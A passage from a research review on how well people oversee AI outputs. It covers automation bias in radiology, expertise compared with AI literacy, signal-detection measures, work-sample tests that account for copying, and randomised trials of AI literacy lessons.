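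Experience reduced the bias but did not remove it, and even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these images wrong. When the suggested category was too high, Dratsch and colleagues measured an average bias of 4.0 in the inexperienced group, 2.4 in the middle group and 1.2 in the very experienced group.

The d′ values are rough because BI-RADS has several categories. A radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong category, which the table counts as a miss. More seriously, nobody read the images without AI, a gap the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the 12 may have been so difficult that radiologists would have misread them without it.

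The suggestions also didn't come from a real AI, though the radiologists believed they came from a new product. The error rate of 12 in 40 was, as Sánchez points out, far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead experienced specialists, but its results are a poor guide to how often this happens in a hospital.

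According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch has suggested teaching users how a system reasons as one way to reduce the bias. The experiment did not test such teaching, and the published results compare participants by their experience in radiology, not by their knowledge of AI.

### Newer evidence from breast screening

A later eye-tracking study makes the comparison that Dratsch and colleagues lacked. Sánchez reports that ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. Among cancers the AI failed to mark, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. With AI, readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

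This result weakens the simplest version of the argument. The readers had the expertise to find most of these cancers unaided, but they often did not use it when the AI left an image unmarked. Task expertise helps an overseer only if she still forms her own answer. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Sánchez also reviews an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. The label does sometimes matter, since the Greek teachers deferred more to an AI when its grade was too harsh. But if doctors are misled mainly because they cannot tell good advice from bad, whatever its source, then teaching them facts about AI solves only part of the problem. In one trial, even physicians who had completed an AI literacy course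 reasoned less accurately when a language model's advice contained errors.

AI can still improve screening overall, despite the 2023 experiment's result about wrong suggestions. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised about 106,000 women and published its final results in 2026, radiologists using a real AI system detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard double reading. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. A system that is usually right can help on most images and still mislead its users on the few it gets wrong. MASAI's overall detection rates don't measure how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes, so they don't overturn the 2023 result.

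### Specialists who give AI too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found what looks like the opposite problem. They gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays to read, sometimes with predictions from a real AI system and sometimes with the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test.

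The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their assessments towards the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. An ideal combination of a radiologist's judgement and the AI's prediction would have been more accurate than the AI alone. The radiologists' judgement therefore added useful information, as the independent-answer argument requires, but they were bad at combining it with the AI's predictions.

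To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists revise their opinions. In simplified form,

log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(own odds)

Own odds are the odds of disease the radiologist gives without AI. AI evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is if the patient has the disease than if she doesn't. (The d here is a weight, unrelated to d′.) If the two sources are independent, an ideal reader gives each a weight of 1. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave their own opinion a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence 0.26.

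Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI's evidence favours disease by a factor of 8. An ideal reader would reach odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist reaches only about 34%. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect.

The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, even though both came partly from the same X-ray. If the AI in the example had only picked up a shadow that the radiologist had already taken into account, its prediction would add nothing, and she should stay at 20% rather than move to 34%. A specialist can therefore give AI too little weight in general and still be misled by it in particular cases, so this result is compatible with Dratsch and colleagues'. In the experiment, AI predictions helped radiologists who were unsure, but did harm when the AI was uncertain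 or when the radiologist was already confident that the patient did not have the condition.

Ignorance of the system does not obviously explain the radiologists' results. Before starting, they read about how the system worked and how accurate it was, studied 50 example cases, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. About 60% had worked with AI tools before. All of them received this introduction, however, so the experiment can't show how much it helped.

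In a 2024 analysis of the same experiment, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, Yu and colleagues looked for characteristics that predicted which of 140 radiologists AI would help. Neither years of experience, specialising in chest radiology, previous use of AI tools nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted this.

This seems to count less against task expertise than against familiarity with AI. Yu and colleagues were predicting how much each radiologist's accuracy changed with AI, but an employer choosing an overseer wants to know how accurate she will be in the end. Radiologists who were more accurate without AI were generally still more accurate with it. Averaging over all cases may also hide the effect of experience. If experienced radiologists resist more bad advice but also ignore more good advice, the two effects could cancel out.

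### What expertise costs

Under-reliance is the usual charge against experts, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, seem to confirm it. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people with no tutoring role to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by praising effort instead of talent. In four of the five rounds, participants saw a verdict from GPT-4, which the researchers had arranged to be right 80% of the time. The table averages those four rounds, except for its first row. (Chen and colleagues' own overall figures for over-reliance, 66.0% and 74.4%, also include the round without AI.)

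| | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Right advice rejected | 18.1% | 10.8% |
| d′ | about 0.40 | about 0.41 |
| c | about 0.71 | about 1.03 |

The tutors caught more of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its correct verdicts, which Chen and colleagues describe as under-reliance by experts. But the two groups were equally good at telling correct verdicts from errors, and the tutors objected more readily. The tutors were also no better at the task without AI, perhaps because everyone had first completed a short lesson on effective praise. They were young, too, with an average age of 22. The experiment shows how people with an expert's confidence but no greater skill respond to AI, and it provides little evidence about people who have both.

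In every 100 verdicts, the tutors' readiness to object led them to catch about 2 more errors and reject about 6 more correct answers. If missing an error is as bad as rejecting a correct answer, this readiness would help only with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time. It does more harm as AI systems improve. Someone who accepted every verdict without reading it would have scored 80%, better than either group.

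Both groups seem to have become worse at telling good verdicts from bad ones once they could see the AI's verdict while deciding. In the round without AI, the tutors judged correctly on about 48% of the items where the AI's verdict would have been wrong, and were mistaken on about 25% of those where it would have been right. If they had objected whenever their unaided answer differed from the AI's, their d′ would have been about 0.63, and the non-tutors' would have been about 0.67. By keeping their own answers, both groups would have caught more of the AI's mistakes, but they would not have scored higher overall, because the AI was more accurate than they were.

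Experts don't always resist AI advice. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, had 173 programmers attempt a short JavaScript problem, then showed them a solution written by GPT-4 and let them revise their own. They measured adoption by how closely the final code resembled the AI's. More expert programmers adopted slightly less of the AI's code (coefficient −0.113), but chance could easily explain the difference (p = .253). Explanatory comments in the AI's code raised adoption (coefficient 0.336), and expertise did not noticeably change that effect.

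All the AI's code was correct, so the experiment could not show whether experts are better at rejecting bad code. The experiment is also a doubtful measure of under-reliance, since a programmer whose own solution already worked had no need to copy another. The study measured expertise by years of experience and self-ratings, which Li and colleagues concede may not reflect real skill. Their result is a reason to doubt that experts always reject good advice, but it does not show whether experts are good overseers.

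A medical trial that Sánchez reviews is a more striking example of AI advice going unused. Fifty physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a much weaker model than those now available. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked poor questions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

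RT Medical (2026) describes a study of brain MRI scans by Schramm and colleagues in which help from a language model improved trainees' accuracy far more than that of senior neuroradiologists. The seniors may have benefited less because they had less room to improve, rather than because they refused good advice.

Task expertise can therefore raise an overseer's sensitivity, while under-reliance depends separately on where she sets her criterion. Benk and Miller's results with word puzzles also suggest this. An expert who knew how often she was wrong could keep the added sensitivity and avoid much of the under-reliance. *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* supports this. In that experiment, AI helped people of low ability more, but among people of equal ability, it gave more help to those with accurate beliefs about their own ability. The people who gained most had low ability and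 knew it. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Martin with a similar result for radiologists. Knowing how good one is at the task differs from both AI literacy and task expertise, and an employer could teach it by giving people regular feedback on their unaided answers.

### Measuring both kinds of knowledge in the same people

To show that task expertise matters more than AI literacy, researchers need to measure both in the same people and see which better predicts who catches errors. A few studies have come close to doing this.

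| Study | Task expertise | Knowledge of AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Chart-reading test, score without AI | GLAT and a self-rating | No planted AI errors |
| Leffrang and colleagues | Programmers' first code, written without AI | AI literacy test | Bad advice on only one task |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Score in practice rounds | Index that includes a two-question quiz | Too few people with real AI knowledge |
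| Yu and colleagues | Years of work, specialty, accuracy without AI | Whether they had used AI tools | Any test of AI knowledge |

Jin and colleagues' results slightly favour task knowledge. Skill at reading charts predicted students' scores a little better than GLAT did, but the sample was so small that the difference could easily be chance. Leffrang and colleagues' data might allow a fairer comparison, because their programmers saw both good and bad suggestions.

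Without such a comparison, studies of AI literacy are hard to interpret, because people who know more about AI often also know more about the task. The West Point cadets in Kahn and colleagues' study, for example, may have been harder to mislead mainly because they were better at identifying aircraft, not because they had more AI background.

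## The case for testing oversight directly

Knowledge of AI and knowledge of the task are both indirect evidence of how well someone oversees AI. A hospital that wants to know whether a radiologist catches its tool's mistakes could test her directly by giving her scans that the tool has already marked, some of them wrongly, and counting the marks she corrects and the marks she leaves alone. On this view, an employer that can test oversight directly shouldn't rely on a literacy score, a degree or a job title instead.

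People's own sense of how well they oversee an AI system isn't a safe substitute for testing them directly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. They were often highly confident even when they missed the silent defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

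### Samples and signs

The argument for direct testing comes from personnel selection. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) traces it to Wernimont and Campbell, who in 1968 distinguished signs from samples. A sign, such as a personality score, indicates how someone is disposed to behave, while a sample, such as an hour on the job, is a piece of the behaviour itself. An AI literacy test is a sign of good oversight, and a review of AI output with known errors is a sample of it.

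Roth and colleagues (2005) noted in *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* that researchers and managers thought work sample tests were among the best predictors of job performance, that applicants liked them, and that the tests showed smaller differences between ethnic groups than cognitive ability tests did.

Their predictive power now looks more modest. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that earlier reviewers had overcorrected the figures. When employers hire by test score, scores vary less among employees than among applicants, which makes the test look less predictive than it is. Reviewers raised the correlations to compensate. But about 80% of the studies had tested people already in the job, whom employers had rarely chosen by that test, so there was usually little to correct. The table gives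 the old and new correlations with job performance, as listed in Master-HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates*.

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 |

A correlation of .33 means that work samples account for about 11% of the differences in job performance. Tests of job knowledge now do slightly better, so testing what people do doesn't always predict performance better than testing what they know. Sackett and colleagues conclude that measures specific to a job tend to outperform general ones. A general AI literacy test looks weak by that standard, but a test of how the hospital's own bleed detector fails might predict about as well as a work sample. These figures concern overall job performance, though, and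 nobody has produced comparable ones for catching AI errors.

### Why one task is not enough

A work sample also has to include many tasks. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, analysed hands-on tests of 26 Navy machinists, who did 11 tasks in a ship's engine room, and 150 Marine riflemen, who did 35 tasks such as giving CPR and measuring distances on a map. Two examiners scored each person and agreed closely. But someone who did well on one task often did badly on the next, and this unevenness accounted for 60% of the variation in the Navy scores and 55% in the Marine scores.

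A score from a single task therefore had a reliability of only .19 in the Navy and .12 in the Marines. Shavelson and colleagues estimated that reaching .80 would take about 17 tasks in the Navy and about 35 in the Marines. If each task took 15 minutes, the Navy test would last over four hours.

In a 1999 reanalysis of science tests for schoolchildren, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, the same team concluded that part of the unevenness in scores came from the occasion. Pupils did better on one task in one session and on another task in a different session, and choosing very similar tasks would not remove that variation.

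How well someone oversees AI probably also varies with the type of error and from day to day. An accountant who spots an invented reference may miss a figure in the wrong currency that they might catch on a better day, so a test with one planted error is a poor basis for certifying anyone.

### The AI floor

Direct tests of people who work with AI have a further problem. If candidates can use an AI system during the test, as they would at work, someone who pastes in the question and submits the reply unread could score as well as a careful user. Peh and colleagues build their framework around this person, whom they call a copier.

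They define an item's AI floor, c, as the pass rate of the best strategy that takes little effort and none of the skill under test. In the simplest case, this is how often the AI's unread output passes. (This c is unrelated to the response criterion, which uses the same letter.) Let F be the probability that a candidate can do the human part of the task, which rises with ability as in the two-parameter model. A candidate who can do it passes. One who can't, with probability 1 − F, submits the AI's output and passes with probability c. The overall chance of passing is therefore

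P = F + (1 − F)c = c + (1 − c)F

This is the three-parameter model, with the AI's chance of success in place of the chance of a lucky guess. Guessing on a four-option question succeeds about a quarter of the time, but the floor set by the AI can be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the floor is 1, everyone passes, so the item measures only the AI.

A floor also makes an item less informative about the people who take it. An item's information is its contribution to the precision of a person's estimated ability:

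information = (slope of P)² ÷ [P(1 − P)]

The slope is how fast the chance of passing rises with ability. With a floor, it is only (1 − c) times as steep as without one. Putting the formula for P into the equation and simplifying gives

share of information kept = 1 − c/P

When a person's ability matches the item's difficulty, F is one half, so P is (1 + c)/2 and the share kept is (1 − c)/(1 + c).

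If the AI's output, submitted unread, passes an item half the time, then c = 0.5. Of 100 candidates whose ability matches the item's difficulty, 50 pass because they can do the task. The other 50 submit the AI's output and 25 of them also pass, so a third of the 75 passes come from people without the skill. The item keeps 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one third, of its information, so three such items give as much information as one that the AI's output always fails. The loss is greater among weaker candidates. If only one in ten can do the task (F = 0.1), the probability of passing (P) is 0.55 and the item keeps about 9% of its information.

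| AI floor (c) | Information kept at the item's difficulty | Items needed to replace one without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 82% | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 60% | 1.7 |
| 0.50 | 33% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 5% | 19 |

Test designers can estimate the floor before any candidate sees the item by having the AI attempt the task repeatedly and marking its answers. A few attempts are not enough to show that the floor is low. If the AI fails all five attempts, the true floor could still be as high as 0.45 (at 95% confidence). To show that it is below 0.10, designers would need 29 failures in a row.

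### Planted errors and false alarms

If a test plants errors in a draft, a candidate who submits the draft unread will fail. Peh and colleagues use this format for one type of question. Their model refused instructions to state falsehoods about the candidate's materials, so a program inserts the errors after the model writes the draft.

But a candidate can also ask an AI to do the checking. When the researchers gave their model the source and a draft containing errors, it corrected every error in all 15 runs. A test that allows this measures the second AI as much as the person. Forbidding it measures the person's own ability better, but may make the test unrealistic if overseers have a second AI at work.

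A test must also score false alarms, because if it contains only wrong outputs, a person can always pass by rejecting everything unread. Peh and colleagues place true but surprising statements beside the errors and require candidates to correct the errors and leave the true statements alone. They score actions the same way, so cancelling an order that no rule forbids counts as a false alarm.

A test also has to record what people do about the errors they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had replaced with errors. The experts agreed less with the planted errors than with the correct ratings, enough to tell a random planted error from a random correct rating 77% of the time (a d′ of about 1.0 under the standard model). Yet they changed only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error, compared with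 17% after seeing a correct rating. Some of their ratings may have needed no change, but a test that measured only their agreement with the AI would not have shown how little their doubts affected their own ratings.

### Why a new model changes the test

Many items have a low floor only because the current model makes a characteristic mistake that a careful person would correct. If the model makes that mistake in nine runs out of ten, the floor is 0.1. A better model might make it in only four runs out of ten, which would raise the floor to 0.6 and cut the information kept from 82% to 25%. A candidate who passes with the new model this year would then have taken a different test from someone who passed with the old model last year, even if every question is the same.

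Peh and colleagues observed the rates in this example without changing the model. When they added six facts to one task's materials, the model made its mistake less than half as often, though the human part of the work stayed the same. They recommend re-estimating every floor whenever the model changes, dropping items that have become too easy for the AI, and using shared items to put old and new scores on one scale.

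Other test items should stay useful for longer. The examiner can add new information halfway through a task, after some candidates have pasted everything into the AI, although a candidate who forwards each message to the AI may still pass. The examiner can also switch the AI off at the end and ask candidates to explain what they submitted. Peh and colleagues mark these explanations against the candidate's own submission, even if it is wrong, so that submitting a mistake and not knowing what one submitted count as separate faults.

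Their evidence comes from about 700 simulated runs with one commercial model, and no real candidates. A plain copier failed 10 of the 16 items in their first question bank. Only three of those ten held up against every low-effort strategy the team could think of, such as pasting the task in pieces. In a later check, only one of 155 copier runs on 12 items passed. These results are probably optimistic, because the team had revised its items against the same model until they worked.

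Peh and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the test they describe, the SIAA Standard, which their employer, the Straits Institute for Applied AI, is developing as a product. They have not released the transcripts, because these contain questions still in use. Anyone can check the algebra of the floor, but the claim that this test resists copying rests on their own account. Their routine screening uses five runs per item, which they calculate is too few to rule out a floor of 0.4.

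### Ability alone and ability with AI

Direct testing would be unnecessary if the people who did best alone also did best with AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) examined this with 667 people, who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone, then nine with a chatbot running either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. People got 55.5% right alone. GPT-4o raised their accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, even though Llama alone got only 39% right.

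Riedl and Weidmann fitted a model that gave each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI. It predicted people's answers better than a model with a single ability. The two abilities correlated at .34, so a person's rank when working alone only loosely predicted their rank with AI. The true correlation may be higher, because three questions answered alone measure solo ability poorly. Among people who answered six questions alone, the correlation was .64. Even at the top of that estimate's interval (.79), about 38% of the variation in ability with AI would be unrelated to solo ability.

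Perspective-taking, or how far a person's prompts took account of what the AI knew and could do, predicted ability with AI. People who did more of it were more accurate with the AI and got better responses from it. Any link with their accuracy when working alone could not be distinguished from zero. Individuals also tended to get better responses on the questions where they did more perspective-taking. Riedl and Weidmann argue that a stable trait such as AI literacy can't explain this last pattern. That seems right, but AI literacy, which they did not measure, could still explain part of the difference between people.

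One weakness of the perspective-taking measure is that language models scored it from the prompts, and a clear, detailed prompt may get a better response whether or not its writer was thinking about what the AI knew. The researchers controlled for length, spelling and readability, but they acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect.

Their main experiment is also only partly about oversight, because people can reach a correct answer by asking the AI a good question as well as by rejecting a bad response. They applied the same kind of analysis to an older dataset that comes closer to oversight. In it, 1,621 people saw an AI's recommendation and explanation but couldn't ask it anything. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse on average than people who worked alone. People also varied widely in how readily they deferred, in some tasks almost as much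 as in their judgement. Someone who defers readily will score well on a test where the AI is usually right and badly on one where it often errs, so an accuracy score from one test can't be applied to a system with a different error rate.

### A workplace scenario in the US Navy

The clearest attempt to compare a workplace test with general AI literacy tests comes from a robotics course for the US Navy. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025) began with Hornberger and colleagues' test and found that parts of it were out of date, including questions based on the assumption that people are better than AI at understanding irony or proving theorems. For the second group of trainees, the team dropped 17 questions and wrote 13 new ones.

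Neither version of the test detected what the trainees had learned. In the second group, scores on short quizzes about the course rose clearly after the AI lessons, but scores on the literacy test did not rise reliably. The team had also written scenario questions for a competition at the end of the course. In one, a trainee is checking a model that predicts landing-gear failures and finds that in many reports the engineers wrote only "mechanical issue". The trainee has to recognise that these vague labels may keep the model from learning useful patterns.

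The table shows how well each test correlated with three practical tasks in the competition.

| Practical task | Revised literacy test | Scenario questions |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining one's choices in writing | .24 | .70 |
| Collecting and organising images to train a model | .51 | .39 |
| Choosing and labelling images to improve a robot's vision | .43 | .61 |

Bogart and colleagues conclude that the scenario questions captured applied skill that the general tests missed. The correlations are consistent with this for two of the three tasks, but they come from only ten people. With so few people, the 95% interval for the correlation of .70 runs from about .13 to .92, and the interval for .24 runs from about −.46 to .76. In the article's text, they also report that the literacy test predicted performance on the written task better, which contradicts their table. The two tests correlated at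 .74, so mostly the same people scored high on both.

None of the three tasks involved catching an AI's errors, and the scenario questions were multiple-choice. Respondents chose what they would do, so these questions come closer to sampling behavior than questions about the subfields of AI, but they still don't involve observing what people do.

### A battery with no trading between layers

Verí proposes combining four layers of tests. The first is a knowledge test such as AICOS-S or GLAT. The second covers how people check claims, using the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale and a short verification task. In the third, people complete a realistic problem with AI and then report how they relied on it. The fourth simulates part of their own job. A software developer, for instance, might have to limit an agent's permissions and recover from a faulty assumption.

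Under Verí's rule, strength in one layer can't make up for failure in another. A candidate who scores 95, 90, 85 and 30 on the four layers averages 75, which would pass if the pass mark were 70. She fails under this rule because she did badly on the layer closest to the job. In one of Verí's examples, a good knowledge score does not excuse giving an agent permission to change files during a task that only requires reading them. Designers could also automatically fail candidates who make certain mistakes.

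Requiring a pass on all four layers makes sense where one lapse can do serious harm, but it also rejects more competent people. If each layer passes a competent person 90% of the time and the layers err independently, only about 66% of competent people will pass all four. Peh and colleagues also require a pass in every area. In their simulations, a single careless fault was enough to fail the whole test when an area had only one item, but it averaged out when each area had two shorter items.

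Verí's middle layers also rely heavily on self-report, which direct testing is supposed to replace. The verification task partly addresses this problem. Verí presents the battery as a design for others to validate, and has not tried it on anyone or shown that it works better than a single score.

### Objections

The most immediate objection is cost, because a precise test needs many cases. In a worked example in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), a reviewer checks 100 cases with errors and 100 without, and the estimate of her d′ has a standard error of about 0.25. Her true sensitivity could be half a point higher or lower. The gap of 0.8 between Reviewers A and B in the first section could be chance, because the set had only 20 errors and the gap's standard error is about 0.5. An employer can perhaps afford such a test for people who read brain scans, but not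 for everyone who uses a chatbot to draft letters. Sackett and colleagues add that work samples don't suit recruits who will learn the job after being hired.

People also behave differently when they know they are being tested. A radiologist who expects planted errors will look for them, but her attention may drift on an ordinary afternoon. The error rate also affects how readily she should object. If half the outputs in a test are wrong and the stakes are equal on both sides, the ideal threshold for objecting, β\*, is 1. If one output in a hundred is wrong at work and the stakes are the same, β\* is 99. She should therefore object much more readily in the test than at work, so her criterion in one is a poor guide to her criterion in the other. Her sensitivity should carry over better, provided that she pays the same attention in both.

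Planting errors in ordinary work would reduce both problems. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* recommends this where natural errors are too rare, using cases that someone has verified by other means. It compares the practice to the simulated emergencies that nuclear reactor operators must handle to requalify. The reviewer knows that planted errors exist but not when to expect one, and the test takes little time away from her job. However, the employer must make sure to remove every planted error she misses, and the results cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

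That last limit gets worse with time. Peh and colleagues plant the kinds of errors that earlier researchers found in machine-written summaries, such as unsupported additions and omissions. If newer systems make fewer of these errors and more of another kind, the test will still produce consistent scores, but it will measure a skill that overseers need less. An employer would have to keep replacing the planted errors as well as re-estimating the floors.

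The most serious objection is that no published study has yet shown that such a test predicts how well people oversee AI at work. Peh and colleagues list this among the evidence they still need and suggest comparing test scores with supervisors' judgements of real work. Supervisors may be poor judges, though, because they too see only the errors that somebody caught. Verí suggests collecting 30 and 60 days of each person's completed work and counting unsupported claims and unauthorised actions. To apply this to an overseer, someone would have to recheck her work independently, including the outputs she approved.

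## Does teaching people about AI improve their judgement or only make them suspicious?

Most of the evidence so far compares people who already know a lot about AI with people who know little. But an employer deciding whether to pay for a course needs to know whether its staff would oversee AI better after taking it.

### Why a correlation is not enough

People who know more about AI also differ in education, motivation and experience, and any of these could make them better at catching errors. Suppose AI literacy has no effect on error-catching, but general education correlates at .40 with both. Literacy and error-catching will then correlate at .40 × .40 = .16, and AI-literate people will look like better overseers. A researcher can adjust for education, but if her measure of it has a reliability of .50, the adjustment only reduces the spurious correlation to .09.

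The distortion can also hide a real benefit of knowing about AI, since people who use AI all day may learn how it fails but also grow careless about checking it. Leffrang and colleagues' experiment with programmers has the same weakness, because it randomised who saw bad code but not who knew about AI.

Randomly assigning people to a lesson removes this problem. If the taught group then oversees AI better, the lesson is the likely cause, although it may have worked by making people feel that they were expected to check. Researchers also have to count both the AI errors people miss and the correct answers they wrongly reject. Those counts show whether the lesson made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones (higher sensitivity, d′) or only more willing to call any answer wrong (a lower response criterion, c).

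### A four-minute text and a two-hour workshop

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school to read either a lesson on ChatGPT or a general introduction. The lesson explained that ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, showed screenshots of its mistakes, and gave advice on using it. Students spent 4.3 minutes on the lesson on average, while the control group spent under a minute on the introduction. Everyone then saw eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from GPT-4o, and decided whether to use it. Four of the answers were wrong.

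*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils in grades 8 and 9 at a French middle school. Of these, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. They also practised in small groups by predicting whether a prompt would work, trying it, judging the answer, and revising the prompt if necessary. Two days later, all 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

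In the table, rejecting a poor prompt counts as catching an error, and rejecting a good one counts as a false alarm. The values of d′ and c come from the group averages.

| Group | Wrong answers or poor prompts rejected | Right answers or good prompts rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, control | 44.1% | 19.1% | about 0.73 | about 0.51 |
| Estonia, lesson | 51.3% | 36.8% | about 0.37 | about 0.15 |
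| France, control | 33.3% | 20.8% | about 0.38 | about 0.62 |
| France, workshop | 48.5% | 25.6% | about 0.62 | about 0.35 |

In Estonia, students who had read the lesson rejected right answers almost twice as often as the control group, a statistically significant difference. They accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the control group, but this difference was not significant. The paper's title says that the lesson does not reduce over-reliance, but 36 students are too few to show that, because the 95% interval for the effect runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13.

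Puppart and Aru's results are compatible with the lesson having created a general aversion to ChatGPT. They doubt that it did, because students would then have rejected more wrong answers too. But if the lesson had lowered c just enough to explain the extra rejections of right answers, and left d′ unchanged, acceptance of wrong answers should have fallen by about 21 points, which is inside the interval. The apparent drop in d′ could easily be due to chance. The lesson most likely made students warier, and there is no sign that it made them better judges.

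With a more accurate AI, this wariness would have led students to make more mistakes. If ChatGPT had been right on nine puzzles in ten and students had behaved the same way, the control group would have made the right decision about 77% of the time and the taught group about 62%.

The students also found the puzzles hard, which made it difficult for them to use what they had learned. When they rejected a wrong answer, they picked the correct one from four alternatives only 22 times out of 69 (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Students who took longer accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, so slower decisions did not go with better judgement.

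The French results are more encouraging. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted fewer of the poor prompts than the control group did, and about as many of the good ones. When they accepted a poor prompt, they asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the control group. Their final answers scored 11.4 out of 20 on average, compared with 10.3 for the control group. Control pupils' answers were about 4 points worse when they replaced a good prompt than when they kept one, while workshop pupils' answers were no worse.

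Even so, whether the workshop improved pupils' ability to tell good prompts from poor ones is uncertain. Averaged over individual pupils, d′ was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without, a difference that chance could explain (p = .150). A study of this size would detect a true difference that large less than one time in three. There is better evidence that the workshop helped pupils judge the chatbot's answers, because the workshop group's judgements depended more on whether the prompt had been good. But this comparison includes only prompts that pupils had accepted, so the two groups did not judge quite the same set of answers.

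Clerc and colleagues also had to assign whole classes to the workshop according to the school timetable. A difference between classes, such as a better science teacher, could therefore look like an effect of the workshop. Their analysis accounted for repeated answers from the same pupil but not for similarities between classmates. In addition, 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. The French study is larger than the Estonian one but provides weaker evidence of cause and effect.

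### Length, content and practice

The most obvious difference between the two studies is that the workshop lasted nearly 30 times as long as the average participant took to read the text. Both groups learned how language models produce text, why they make mistakes and how to prompt them, but only the French pupils practised judging and correcting a chatbot's work.

Practice is a plausible explanation for the better result, especially because the test called for the skill the pupils had practised. The workshop used prompts from other subjects, so the pupils did apply what they had learned in a new setting, but revising prompts in a science lesson is similar to revising them in a workshop. The Estonian students' test was less similar to what they had been taught, because they had learned general facts about ChatGPT and then had to find a flaw in a mathematical argument.

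The French pupils also had more ways to act on a suspicion. They could compare a prompt with the exercise sheet and see what was missing without knowing the answer, and they could question the chatbot further. The Estonian students saw only a screenshot, so those who suspected an error had to solve the puzzle themselves.

The two studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which of these explanations is right. Length alone is a doubtful explanation, because Puppart and Aru describe a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance among university students. That text was about as long as the Estonian one, but its readers then worked with a simulated AI system instead of ChatGPT.

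In 2021, Chiang and Yin found that a short text reduced over-reliance on AI by warning people about one specific weakness, that AI systems perform worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. In 2022, they studied how lessons in machine learning affect laypeople's reliance on a model.

### Playing the part of a language model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a more active kind of lesson on 274 American adults. Some spent about 15 minutes acting as a language model in training. They guessed the next word in a text, imitated sample answers, and picked whichever of two acceptable answers would earn a higher reward. The others watched a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. The first asked for donations to a children's charity, the second tried to get money by any means and for no particular cause, and the third recommended hotels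 while promoting certain "featured" ones.

The role-players rated their own AI literacy higher than the video group did, at 55.2 compared with 51.4 on a ten-item version of MAILS. They were also less likely to be persuaded, with odds 42% lower than the video group's (95% interval: 4% to 65% lower). If half of the video group had been persuaded, about 37% of the role-players would have been.

But all three chatbots became less persuasive, including the charity's. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have built resistance to both manipulative and legitimate persuasion. They see some signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, the role-players offered more than the video group to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). However, these figures exclude everyone who refused, and the participants knew no real money would change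 hands.

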